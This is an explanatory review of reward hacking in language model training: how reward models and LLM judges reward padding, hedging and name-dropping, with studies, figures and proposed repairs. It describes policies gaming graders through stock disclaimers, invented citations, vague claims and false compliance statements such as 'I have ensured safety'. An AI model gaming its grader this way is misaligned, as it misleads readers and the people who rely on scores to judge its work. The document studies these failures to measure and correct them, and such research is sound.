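# Hedging, padding and name-dropping as learned shortcuts in language model answers

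## How answers are graded, and what the three habits are

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions usefully. In much of this later training, the model writes answers, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a formula. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

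Graders can reward features of a text that do not help the reader. Three such features recur in research on language model answers. Hedging weakens or broadens a claim, for instance with disclaimers or words that express doubt. Padding adds length without adding information. Name-dropping inserts technical terms, names or sources that a grader recognises but the answer does not use. Careful writers also express doubt, give detail and cite sources, so it is hard to tell when a model has learned one of these features only as a shortcut to a higher score.

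Shortcuts are possible because developers cannot directly measure what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective from the proxy reward, the score that training uses in its place. Early in training, the two usually rise together. Under strong optimisation, the model produces kinds of answers that were rare in the grader's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of those answers. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stalls or falls.

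### Comparisons, reward models and LLM judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, the instruction-following model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the instruction-following model to produce answers that score higher.

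A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. The Bradley-Terry model connects those numbers to people's choices. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over all the recorded comparisons, with $y_c$ the answer the person chose and $y_r$ the one the person rejected.

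The formula does not include the rater's reason for a choice. If raters often picked the longer of two answers because it was more complete, the reward model can lower its loss by tracking either completeness or length, and length is much easier to detect. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) suggest that graders' preference for long answers may have begun this way.

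An LLM judge does not need this fitting. A developer prompts an existing language model to choose between two answers or to score a single answer. In one baseline from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the rating to lie between 0 and 1. Such judges are cheaper than human raters, but Wang and colleagues point out that the judges' blind spots and linguistic biases carry over into the training signal.

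### Rubric rewards

A rubric breaks the judgement up. It is a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt, and an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as a weighted share:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In their experiments, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labelled each one. The researchers then set the weights by label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls (errors the answer should avoid).

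An invented example shows the arithmetic. A parent asks whether she can give ibuprofen to her four-year-old, who has chickenpox and a fever. A plain answer would be: "No. Studies link ibuprofen during chickenpox to serious skin infections. Give children's paracetamol instead, at the dose on the packet." (Paracetamol is acetaminophen in the United States.) Suppose the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Plain answer |
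|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | Essential | 1.0 | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | Important | 0.7 | Met |
| Tells the parent to seek medical help if the child gets worse | Optional | 0.3 | Not met |

The plain answer scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.0 = 0.85. If it also said "Please consult a healthcare professional," a strict judge would still mark the third criterion as unmet, since the sentence does not mention the child getting worse. A lenient judge would mark it as met, raising the score to 1.0, even though the parent still would not know which signs to watch for.

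Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which avoids hand-set weights but makes it harder to see where the points came from. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that allows negative weights on undesirable properties, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the property. However, every weight in the paper's training data was positive.

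### How scores change the policy

Many of the rubric experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the advantage of answer $i$, the quantity that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, as

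$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

for a group of $G$ answers. If three of four answers to the chickenpox question score 0.85 and the one with the added disclaimer scores 1.0, that answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Because the formula divides by the spread, a small but consistent gain in points can become a strong training signal when the answers are otherwise alike.

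Most set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It should discourage strange text more than it discourages stock disclaimers, which most starting models already produce readily.

### Three ways in which length changes a score

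An answer's length can affect its score because the grader prefers a certain length without being told to, because the grading scheme gives points for coverage, or because the rules explicitly penalize or limit length. These causes have different remedies, and studies do not always separate them.

A grader has an unprompted preference for length if it favours the longer of two answers even when the extra text adds nothing and its instructions don't ask for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found this preference in both reward models and LLM judges by comparing answers before and after controlled rewriting. In principle, a better grader would fix this.

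A grader that gives points for coverage, however, may be applying its instructions correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that longer answers have more opportunities to satisfy positive criteria in HealthBench, the company's set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The way rubrics are weighted strengthens this effect. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, named items, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6% went to verified correctness and to things an answer should leave out. On HealthBench the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it can be bloated or subtly wrong.

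Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. On a scale where 1 means all available rubric points, scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 extra characters. This increase reflects more than length, since asking for a detailed answer also changes what the model writes about. When the researchers corrected the scores of ten models for length, the ranking stayed the same on scenarios built from real laboratory records and shifted only slightly on the simpler scenarios.

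*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) provides evidence on whether judges reward coverage or length itself. Six judges graded six sets of answers against rubrics. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with median rank correlations between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge. This pattern disappeared between writers. The three sets that averaged about 230 characters per answer had a mean score of 0.875, and the three that averaged about 520 had a mean of 0.868. The likely explanation is that longer answers to the same question tend to cover more criteria, and the judges were giving credit for the criteria. However, the short and long sets came from different families of models, so a preference for length could have made up for weaker content in the long ones.

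Deducting points for length is the direct remedy, and it changes results a good deal. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 in a HealthBench answer, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The rate is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of the models, and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, had the highest raw HealthBench score of the five models in the system card, 64.2, but the lowest after the adjustment, 50.9.

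A length penalty of this kind becomes another target to optimize for. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system that its developers tuned to HealthBench Professional. In their data, answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, because they left out items the rubric required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68 and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71, but above 5,000 the penalty outweighed the gain. The developers therefore instructed the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and not exceed 4,000.

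The equivalent during training is a length penalty, which subtracts an amount from the reward for each token written. It affects the three habits unequally. At an assumed 0.001 per token, 200 tokens of padding would lower the reward by 0.2. The disclaimer in the chickenpox example has fewer than ten tokens, so it would lose less than 0.01 to the penalty and could gain 0.15. A developer can also stop generation at a fixed length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a limit of 32,768 tokens per output, later raised to 65,536, which is far too high to discourage padding in an ordinary answer.

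Rubrics can also include conciseness, but it seldom carries much weight. A rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reprints calls for a conciseness criterion only where brevity is valued, and classes it as optional. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, it would be worth 0.3, less than a third as much as an essential fact.

### The habits and their legitimate relatives

Each row of the table below gives a sentence that would turn the plain answer to the chickenpox question into an example of one of the habits. Hedging has four rows because graders treat its forms differently. The last column gives a similar sentence that would help the parent.

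| Habit | Example | Legitimate relative |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging: doubt words | "Ibuprofen might perhaps not be the best choice." | "Studies show a link with skin infections but do not prove that ibuprofen causes them." |
| Hedging: alternatives | "Avoid ibuprofen, or else give it in a low dose." | "Give paracetamol, or nothing at all if she is comfortable." |
| Hedging: boilerplate disclaimer | "This is not medical advice. Please consult a healthcare professional." | "Call a doctor if the skin around a spot becomes hot, red and painful." |
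| Hedging: vague claim | "Some medicines suit children better than others during an illness." | "The right dose depends on her age, so follow the packet." |
| Padding | "You asked about ibuprofen and chickenpox. Chickenpox is a common illness, and many parents have questions about it." | "Do not give her aspirin either. In children it can cause a rare but dangerous illness." |
| Name-dropping | "This reflects varicella-zoster pathophysiology, NSAID pharmacokinetics and current guidelines." | "The NHS advises against ibuprofen in chickenpox unless a doctor recommends it." |

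Doubt words can gain or lose points, depending on how the rubric is worded. The physicians who wrote the rubrics for Zhao and colleagues matched the wording to the strength of the evidence, so that "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" are different claims. Their list of safety errors includes presenting conditional evidence as a definite diagnosis. Under such a rubric, the right amount of doubt is part of a correct answer. This calibrated uncertainty matches the evidence and shows the reader how far to rely on the claim, whereas the doubt words in the table do neither.

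Offering alternatives earns credit from a judge that checks only whether the right option appears. "Avoid ibuprofen, or else give it in a low dose" contains the advice the essential criterion requires, along with advice that contradicts it. A judge that compares the answer's final recommendation with the correct one would reject it.

Some rubrics have a criterion for safety language, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that a policy can satisfy such criteria by appending stock disclaimers. A useful warning includes the sign that should prompt action.

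Vague claims have a different advantage in being hard to prove false. Bharadwaj and colleagues define this form of hedging as using broad statements that touch on many aspects of a question superficially instead of giving concrete information. One of their examples replaces the claim that exercise reduces visceral fat, and with it inflammation and diabetes risk, with the claim that exercise helps with weight and supports health, which is true but which a reader could have guessed.

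An answer can also be nothing but hedging. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalisation, most refusals to answer scored near the bottom of the scale, but wordy refusals tended to score higher than short ones.

Padding covers repetition, filler and restating the question or its context. Needed detail also lengthens an answer, and the warning about aspirin in the table is about as long as the padding beside it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judge that a longer list does not give stronger coverage if its items are repetitive, generic, irrelevant, unsupported or inaccurate. In practice, padding and needed detail can be hard to separate. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate excess length with a stretched sentence on the benefits of exercise, but that sentence also specifies 30 minutes of activity a day, which some readers would want to know. It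 also mentions cortisol and says that people "may experience" the benefits. A grader that preferred the stretched version could be responding to the length, the added facts, the word "may" or the technical term.

Name-dropping includes unnecessary jargon as well as the names of studies, organisations and guidelines. Rubrics can directly encourage it. Some criteria in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark required an answer to state the relevant medical rule and name a supporting source, although the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. An answer could therefore reach the correct conclusion and still lose points. The researchers reasonably argue that a named source lets a clinician check the advice, but training a model on such scores can encourage it to add sources whether or not they fit. When building the rubrics, the researchers checked whether a cited guideline's recommendation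 applied to the case by looking at the patient's age and condition, the type of test, the threshold and the version of the document, and the same checks can be used to tell whether a source named in an answer is relevant.

Another device, similar to name-dropping, is the compliance claim, a statement inside an answer that the answer is correct or meets the grading criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the example "I have ensured safety", written by a model that has not done so. In a compliance claim, the words that match the rubric describe the answer itself rather than its subject.

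### When a feature counts as a learned shortcut

A feature counts as a learned shortcut if it raises the score, becomes more common during training and doesn't help the reader. Researchers can test the first condition by grading the same answer with and without the feature. To test the second, they have to count the feature in answers from successive stages of a training run. People can assess the third, as can a reference judge, which is stronger than or different from the training judge whose scores are used in training. The reference judge's own scores are not used in training. If it works from the same rubric, it can catch the training judge's mistakes but not what the rubric leaves out, so the third condition also requires comparing answers without the rubric.

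In practice, a feature can meet some of these conditions and not others. A grader may be biased towards jargon even if no policy trained on its scores uses more of it. A policy may write longer answers after training as a side effect of something else it learned, even if length doesn't raise its score. A feature can also meet the first two conditions and be a real improvement. For example, if training teaches the policy to tell parents which skin changes should send them to a doctor, the answer becomes more useful as well as scoring higher on the rubric.

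Answer length alone cannot replace this test, because a model can shorten an answer by cutting the explanation and keeping the disclaimer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on rubrics reduced the average answer from 683 tokens for the original model to about 364, but the paper cautions that shorter answers do not rule out shortcuts.

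## Tests that edit an answer and watch the score

Grading an answer with and without a feature such as padding clearly shows the feature's effect on the score only if the two versions are otherwise identical. Even then, the test can't show whether a policy would learn the feature, because it doesn't train a policy on the scores.

In practice, the two versions nearly always differ in other ways too. A language model asked to lengthen an answer also tends to add facts and technical terms, and its rewording alone may raise or lower the score.

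### Rewriting every answer twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues controlled for the rewording by applying it to both versions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered a question, then rewrote its answer with more of some feature, for example making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote the long version to make it shorter. The graders saw only the two rewrites and compared them. Changes that GPT-4o tends to make whenever it rewords text affect both rewrites, so they should largely cancel out. Facts added with the extra length may not cancel out, because the shorter rewrite can drop them.

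The study covered length, jargon, vagueness, list formatting and agreement with the user, with 100 questions for each. The length and jargon questions came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. The vagueness questions were about language technology research, where readers need detail. The graders were four open reward models, all trained on the same set of comparisons, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair.

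Let $g_i$ be 1 if the grader prefers the edited version of pair $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $h_i$ record the majority vote of the three people in the same way. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |g_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the grader prefers the edited version. Its ideal value is the rate at which people prefer that version, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the grader and the human majority disagree. A grader can have the right skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if the grader and the human majority each preferred the edited version in 40 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, both skews would be 40% and the miscalibration would be 80%.

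Across the five features, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, and the figure was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they did not favour technical language overall, but this was more than twice the human rate of 20.9%. At those two rates, unrelated choices would conflict in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon did not help predict people's. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

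The researchers also correlated the difference in a feature between two answers with which answer was chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's, but the opposite signs matter more, because people tended slightly to choose answers with less of the features that the reward model favoured.

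These comparisons rest on small human samples. With 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The raters also often disagreed about length. Their reported agreement was 71.9%, but a two-to-one vote counts as two-thirds agreement, so the lowest possible value is 66.7%, and all three raters must have agreed on only about one pair in six. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, but those three raters were the paper's authors, who knew what the test was for.

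### Where the preferences came from, and a repair

In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, an answer with jargon had beaten one without it 54.4% of the time, and an answer formatted as a list had beaten one that wasn't 65.5% of the time. A reward model could have learned to use both features as shortcuts for judging quality. People's preferences on length were about the same in this sample as on the edited pairs, where they usually chose the shorter version, so the reward models probably score longer answers higher for some other reason.

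To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

Conflict fell by about 23 points for vagueness and by 17 for jargon, which together made up most of the gain. For length it fell by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0), so the training may not have improved agreement on length, though it did make the reward models choose the longer version less often. Because every counterexample pairs the feature with a worse answer, this training could also lead a reward model to give lower scores to technical terms or explanations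 that the reader needs.

### Padding: reward models that now prefer the short wrong answer

In newer reward models, a correction for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong solution of similar length (184 words) and a stretched version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is stretched.

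| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution stretched | Stretched, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The percentages show how often each reward model preferred the correct solution. The oldest of the five, from the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. It seemed accurate on the stretched solutions only because the correct one was much longer. The four newer models scored 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct solution was the long one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such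 efforts can create the opposite bias.

Llama-3.1-8B, the fairly small model that lengthened the answers, may have introduced mistakes that caused part of the drop. On RewardBench2, a broad set of prompts, the newer models' scores instead rose with answer length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The longer answers there may have been better.

The last column of the table shows a repair that needs no retraining. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over stretched correct solutions and over short ones, and scaled the difference between the averages to length 1. The result, $p$, is a direction that stands for verbosity. They then removed that component from every answer:

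$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Accuracy on stretched solutions rose in all four newer models, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B. The OpenAssistant model fell back to guessing.

LLM judges also vary in how often they prefer padded answers. An early test asked for lists, such as examples of round fruits, and padded the answers by repeating items. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) recount in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded list more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10% of the time. But when they compared GPT-4's choices with people's, they found that it often picked the longer reply in conversations where people had preferred the shorter one. *BabelJudge* (2026) extends the repetition test to other languages by appending repeated sentences, which makes an answer longer and strictly worse.

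*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two edits to help separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. One adds filler to an answer, and the other removes some of its content. Three judges preferred the padded answer, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude leaned towards the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was missing content, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore distinguish filler from content, at least when the difference was this obvious.

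### Why graders punish doubt words and reward vague claims

Results on hedging look contradictory. Graders mark down answers that express doubt, but the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (January 2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave the OpenAssistant reward model short answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Answers with words of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", scored 0.82, and answers with words of doubt scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful answers means a 99.7% chance that a person would prefer the plain one.

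The human choices in the reward model's training datasets were far less lopsided, with doubt words appearing in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The reward model amplified this slight difference until it almost always favored answers without doubt words, at least on one-line answers about capital cities.

Fein and colleagues found the same penalty in newer reward models. They added a fixed opening, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", to the correct answer, which left the rest of the text unchanged and so avoided the problems of rewriting. With this opening, the five reward models ranked the correct answer above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model, which was already close to chance, to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

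Expressing doubt did not help wrong answers either, although it would have been appropriate there. Given two versions of a wrong answer to a mathematics question, the four newer models chose the doubtful one at most 5.6% of the time. But on a set of general-knowledge questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the doubtful version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time. Removing a doubt direction from the models' internal representations, by the same method as for length, brought the average penalty for doubt close to zero.

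Larger LLM judges seem to be less affected by hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a test that gave the judge the reference answer and asked only whether another answer was correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were unedited, but 47.8% after GPT-4o added doubt words. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the figures were 94.8% and 91.8%. Human judges based their decisions on whether the answer was correct.

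The most recent test, in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), had current models choose between wrong answers in confident wording and right answers in doubtful wording. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 99.0% of pairs, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 did so in more than 92%. These figures may overstate how well the judges resist confident wording, because the questions had clear factual answers and the judges were instructed to focus on correctness. Also, the paper's own example of a doubtful answer, that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, contains no word of doubt.

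This doesn't contradict the finding on vagueness, because the edits change different things. Doubt words lower the stated confidence in a claim without changing its content. The vagueness instruction asked GPT-4o for an overview that "sounds comprehensive", and such an answer can still sound confident. The questions also differ. When a question has one short answer, the two versions differ only in doubt, but on a broad research question a grader may give credit for the number of topics mentioned.

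The preference for vague answers may partly be a preference for lists. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example, the specific answer is in prose, while the vague one has labelled headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". In their test of formatting, graders preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs. A cleaner edit would keep the format fixed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses this kind of control when editing a different feature. Its instructions are to rewrite a scientific claim so that it goes further than the evidence allows, while keeping the facts, the register and, within a set tolerance, the length.

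Together, the two preferences mean that a model unsure of its facts would lose points by admitting it and could gain points by making broad claims instead. Readers would be worse off, since doubt words are useful when they are accurate. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people had to decide whether to rely on a model's answers to hard trivia questions. They decided correctly 97% of the time when wrong answers came with doubt words and right answers came with words of certainty. Without any such words, they relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time. None of these experiments tests the effect of adding a boilerplate disclaimer or a second, alternative answer, which are also forms of hedging.

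### Invented sources and borrowed authority

Invented sources mislead current judges more than confident wording does. Yin and colleagues had a language model add one or two fake citations and some academic jargon to wrong answers. One edited answer, to a question about what happens when a phone charges past 100%, cited a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that the phone dies. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer, with 500 pairs per test.

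| Judge | Wrong answer longer | Wrong answer confident, right one doubtful | Wrong answer with invented sources | Invented sources, judge warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

The paper gives no results for the same pairs before editing, so some of the errors may come from questions the judges would have got wrong without the edits. The last column shows the effect of warning the judge that citations and jargon do not make an answer correct. The warning recovered between 12 and 24 points on the same pairs, so at least that much of the loss must come from how the answers were worded.

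The effect of the sources alone is harder to isolate because the researchers edited both answers. The wrong answer gained citations and jargon, and the rewriting model made the right answer more casual. In one pair, the right answer to a question about vaccines and autism reads "I believe there's no link" and ends "not totally sure though". A judge that rejected it could have been reacting to the doubt. The warning also included an instruction not to mark down an answer for sounding unsure.

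Other tests make smaller edits. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) uses a template to generate a plausible book reference with an author, year and page number. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) inserts bracketed citation markers without changing the prose. Its edits to tone and length do change the prose, so six computer science students compared 500 edited answers with the originals to check that quality had not dropped.

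Adding references does not always raise an answer's score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes two failed attempts with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In one, the researchers appended genuine references on the general topic to existing answers. In the other, they modelled the references on GPT-4's answers and spread them through the text. The judge's explanations often gave unnecessary citations as a reason for a lower score. One explanation is that those references supported nothing in particular, while the invented paper on phones was cited as evidence for the claim at issue. If so, a policy should get less reward for a list of sources at the end of an answer than for a false attribution inside a sentence.

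In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) corrupted the references in answers to scientific questions and left the answers themselves alone. Four judges, none with access to the sources, became 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer when its references had wrong years or scrambled titles. Swapping the web links between references shifted their preferences by only 2 to 4 points. Wrong years in the past also lowered preference more than impossible years in the future. The references clearly affected the judgments, but a policy could probably satisfy the judges with a list that looks right even if its links are wrong.

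Hou and colleagues also analysed 12,249 existing comparisons without editing the answers. People tended to prefer answers that drew on a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations overall. The judges preferred variety more strongly than people did, and none of them clearly preferred more citations. The researchers caution against treating these correlations as causal.

Signs of authority can sway a judge even when they are outside the answer's text. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes tests that attached labels to otherwise unchanged answers. Judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and both over those labelled as a language model's. They also favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950. A policy usually cannot attach such labels, but it can write "experts agree" in its answer.

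### From edited answers to a model's own answers

A policy learns only from answers it produces. An invented citation may fool a judge one time in five, but training cannot reinforce it if no sampled answer contains one. Edits also tend to create larger differences than those among a policy's sampled answers. The lengthened solutions in Fein and colleagues' test were nearly three times as long as the originals, and sampled answers to one school mathematics problem would rarely vary that much in length.

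To approximate training more closely, Fein and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 64 sampled answers to the same question. Length and reward were only weakly linked among these unedited answers, with an average absolute correlation of 0.076 on mathematics problems and 0.10 on general prompts. Removing the length direction brought both figures closer to zero, but it raised the accuracy of the chosen mathematics answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general prompts, it improved length-adjusted win rates for four of the five reward models. The bias that caused drops of up to 25 points on edited answers therefore has little effect in a single round of selection. Training repeats the selection many times and could amplify even a weak link, but Fein and colleagues did not test this.

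There is some indirect evidence that policies learn the preference against doubt words. Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families at different stages of development. The models expressed doubt more often than certainty before reinforcement learning from human feedback, and certainty more often than doubt afterwards, as a penalty on doubt words would produce. However, OpenAI and Meta trained these models with their own reward models, and Zhou and colleagues tested only OpenAssistant's reward model.

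## Training on preference scores, with and without a length penalty

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that length accounted for much of the measured improvement from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Several research teams had already noticed that this training made a model's answers longer, but most had dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained policies on ordinary reward models, then repeated the training with a reward that measured only length. The policies trained on length alone did about as well in the same preference test.

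The experiments used Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, and PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm of the time. The three settings used different sets of comparisons to train the reward model. WebGPT contains 19,600 human choices between long answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of technical answers from the StackExchange websites, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chat replies from a language model that was prompted to write a better reply and a worse one.

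To separate gains from length and gains from anything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin $b$, they compared the average reward before and after training:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in the bin from both models, and $N$ is the total. A policy that only moved its answers into longer bins would score zero, however much its overall reward rose.

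| Setting | Average length before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The method works poorly when training changes length a lot, because few bins then hold answers from both models. This was a problem for WebGPT and Stack, so the researchers repeated the runs with three times the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which held the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens. The non-length share was 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack's share may be larger partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

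### A reward for length alone

The length-only reward did not favour unlimited length. It set a target $L$ and took off points for missing it in either direction:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly $L$ tokens scores 1, and an answer half that length scores 0.5. The target $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. OpenAI models, prompted to imitate human raters, then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

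| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Training on length alone, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The simulated raters may themselves favour long answers, but that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the policy trained on length wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and still beat it, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the drift penalty is the reason. It discourages text the starting model would be unlikely to write, such as repetitive filler, so the policy may have reached the target length by adding description instead. Without the penalty, answers on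 WebGPT and RLCD grew longer and won less often. Some of the text added in training may therefore have been useful, which makes a rise in length weak evidence of padding.

The reward models tended to give longer answers higher scores, which had a modest basis in the data. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded choice in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The models gave both answers similar scores in most pairs, but when they scored one much higher, rightly or wrongly, it tended to be the longer one. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

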